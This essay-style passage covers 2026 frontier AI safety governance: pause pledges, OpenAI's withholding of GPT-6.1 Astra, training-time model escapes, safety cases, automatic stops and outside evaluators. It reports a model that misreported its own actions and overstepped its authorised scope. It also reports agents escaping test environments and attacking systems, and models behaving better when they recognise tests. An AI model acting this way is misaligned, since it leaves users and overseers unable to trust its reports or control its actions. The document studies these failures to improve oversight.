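Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the companies' policies in 2025 and found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on publishing plans for future safeguards and reports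 on the risks of Anthropic's models.

The argument for dropping the pledge is that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones overtake it and the world is no safer. This may be true when rivals are close behind. They usually are, so a promise that applies only to a company with a comfortable lead will rarely apply. Anthropic paused some of its training in August 2026, which shows that a company can stop without having promised to, but outsiders can't count on that happening.

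The EU's code of practice comes closest to making a developer answer the questions beforehand. Companies that sign it have to write down how they will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and leave a margin for error. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if its risks meet that standard. Otherwise they must take steps that can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. Withdrawal is much more explicit in the code than in the companies' own frameworks. The code's main weakness is that each company proposes its own standard, although the European Commission can challenge it.

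In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the code and California's law. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements. The legal risk process covers models that the company has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

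### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, as an update to a model only a month or so old. On 28 September it announced that it wouldn't. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas:

- Honesty about its work. It did not always tell users accurately which actions it had taken.
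- "Scope authorization", OpenAI's term for staying within what the user has allowed. The model would carry on with a task without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools or services when this might be unsafe.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, so the update undid some recent progress.

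Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the update had also reduced "model laziness", which is when an AI stops before it has finished a task. Jain said it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle is useless for long tasks, but some obstacles are deliberate restrictions that it should not bypass.

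An agent that keeps going for longer will overstep more often, even if it is no more reckless at each step. Suppose an agent does something unauthorised in one step out of 1,000. If it stops after 20 steps, it has a 2% chance of overstepping during a task, but if it takes 200 steps, it has an 18% chance. To keep the risk at 2% over 200 steps, it would have to overstep about a tenth as often at each step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) made the same point about an earlier internal model, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

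GPT-6.1's two faults also make each other worse. Overstepping raises the chance of a failure (p), and an inaccurate report lengthens the time to detect it. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the user can restore it that afternoon if the agent reports the deletion, but may find out months later, after the backup has gone, if the agent reports that everything went well.

OpenAI could have narrowed the release instead, for example by offering the model as a chatbot without tools. But this would have removed most of the benefit of a more persistent agent and left the dishonesty in place. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, so the delay did them little harm. Blocking the release was sensible, and probably easier than it would have been for a company without a good model already on sale.

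OpenAI said it would investigate why the model had got worse. It also hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and turn it into later GPT-6 models, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company was holding back.

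The plan to retrain the model carries its own risk. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause. He wants evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. Andrea Baronchelli, another expert, compares the decision to a carmaker refusing to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also points out that the information released so far doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. OpenAI hasn't said publicly how far below its standard the model fell, so outsiders can't tell whether the standard is strict or the model was unusually bad.

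### Why a check before release comes too late

The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 happened during training and tests, and DT Next reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed attacks by models that had escaped their testing environments. A company that reviews its models only at release would have had no reason to stop any of these models before the attacks.

A check before release made more sense when models could only write text, since a model without users couldn't do much. An agent in training can run programs and may practise the same task thousands of times. These runs count towards N, the number of uses in the formula for expected harm, as customers' tasks do. They may also be riskier, because the developer hasn't finished teaching the model how to behave and sometimes switches off safeguards to measure its full abilities.

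The Preparedness Framework already requires safeguards during development at the Critical level. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this level as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. But OpenAI first designated a model Critical on 1 September 2026, about seven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. A threshold protects people during training only if the developer assumes a model may have crossed it, even before tests confirm this.

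OpenAI now divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how the model will behave, and more on the model's own alignment once the model has wider access. This order is sensible because isolation doesn't depend on the model being aligned.

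In the research stage, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape this isolation. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

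The automatic stop is probably the more valuable of the two. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged the September escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. A 35-second switch would have saved little of that time unless someone had decided to use it.

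### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, the same day it announced the GPT-6.1 decision, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to justify any frontier reinforcement learning run with structured safety documentation before continuing it. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases.

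For the hosted email agent, part of a safety case might look like this:

- Claim: no user can lose more than $100 a day through the agent's purchases.
- Argument: every purchase goes through a program that enforces the limit, and the agent has no other way to pay.
- Evidence: tests of that program, and a complete list of the agent's tools.

A critic can see exactly what to attack. If the agent can also send gift cards by email, the argument fails.

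The case for a training run is much harder to make. The developer has to argue that training isn't teaching the model to misbehave, that the model couldn't get out if it tried, and that staff would notice and stop it in time. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI's guidelines would handle this:

1. The team responsible for the run writes the case, covering alignment, containment and monitoring.
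2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If staff don't respond to a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
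5. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to pause every run that depends on it.

The leader in charge of a run also answers for its safety in performance reviews. After a serious incident, OpenAI would look for the cause, publish its findings and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

The new guidelines would have required somebody to check whether each missed warning before the Hugging Face attack undermined the case for continuing. OpenAI is still putting the guidelines into practice, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

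### Doubts about safety cases

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. AI developers have no equivalent of the decades of data that aircraft engineers have on how metal cracks, so they have to predict how a model that doesn't exist yet will behave from the behaviour of weaker ones. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) supports the method but concludes that more has to happen before such cases can substantially inform decisions.

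A safety case can also miss a danger, because it addresses only those its writers thought of. thezvi raises this worry about OpenAI's guidelines and doubts that even full compliance would produce a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, though he still thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement. One way to guard against unlisted dangers is to include limits that work whatever the cause, such as cutting off internet access.

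Test results may also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. The guidelines tell staff to track whether this happens, but their measurements would look reassuring even if a model were hiding its recognition well.

Even in aviation, people can write a safety case to defend a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway. An AI company has no 30-year record to rely on, but it has a similar reason to look for reassurance when it wants to start a training run.

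In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on safety engineering to rethink how AI developers use safety cases. They argue that a safety case should extend from development into the period after deployment. The Nimrod example supports this, because a safety case that isn't revised soon stops matching the system, which for AI could happen within weeks.

OpenAI's dissent report is a good response to this bias, and several vetoes are better than one, provided the reviewers are reasonably independent. Suppose each of three reviewers would spot the fatal flaw in half of all bad cases. One bad case in eight gets through if they judge independently, but almost half might if they read the same summary and feel the same pressure to start the run. thezvi would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

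He would also count any attempt by a model to break its limits as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it, which would help prevent the normalization of deviance.

### When developers judge their own risk

The people who hold these vetoes all work for the company that profits from the model. They may be honest, and they know far more about the model than any outsider. But they lose money and status when a rival gets ahead, while people outside the company bear much of the harm if the model attacks somebody.

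Dissent inside a company depends on whether employees think it is safe to disagree. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then warned in an open letter that this could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken rules on sensitive information and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but whoever writes the next dissent report may still remember the dismissals.

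David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, also resigned. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he writes that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and people need to look beyond rules to the companies' culture. People who resign in protest aren't a random sample of employees, but Robinson was unusually well placed to see how the company turned its test results into public claims.

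Outside assessors can help developers decide whether and how to deploy a system. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its safety cases and its models during training and internal use. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will look at whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether tests or internal use have shown such behaviour, and whether monitors would catch it.

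OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so, which is a useful protection because readers will at least know that something is missing. But thezvi points out that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

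An outside assessor can't remove the pressure from competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (1 December 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that all developers show adequate safeguards at a series of capability thresholds before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone may fall behind, whereas under shared rules each developer would know what its rivals have to do.

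The proposal would answer the objection that led Anthropic to drop its pledge, but only if somebody enforced the rules. OpenAI has not specified where the first threshold lies or what a developer must do to pass it, so for now a company could agree to the proposal without changing its plans.
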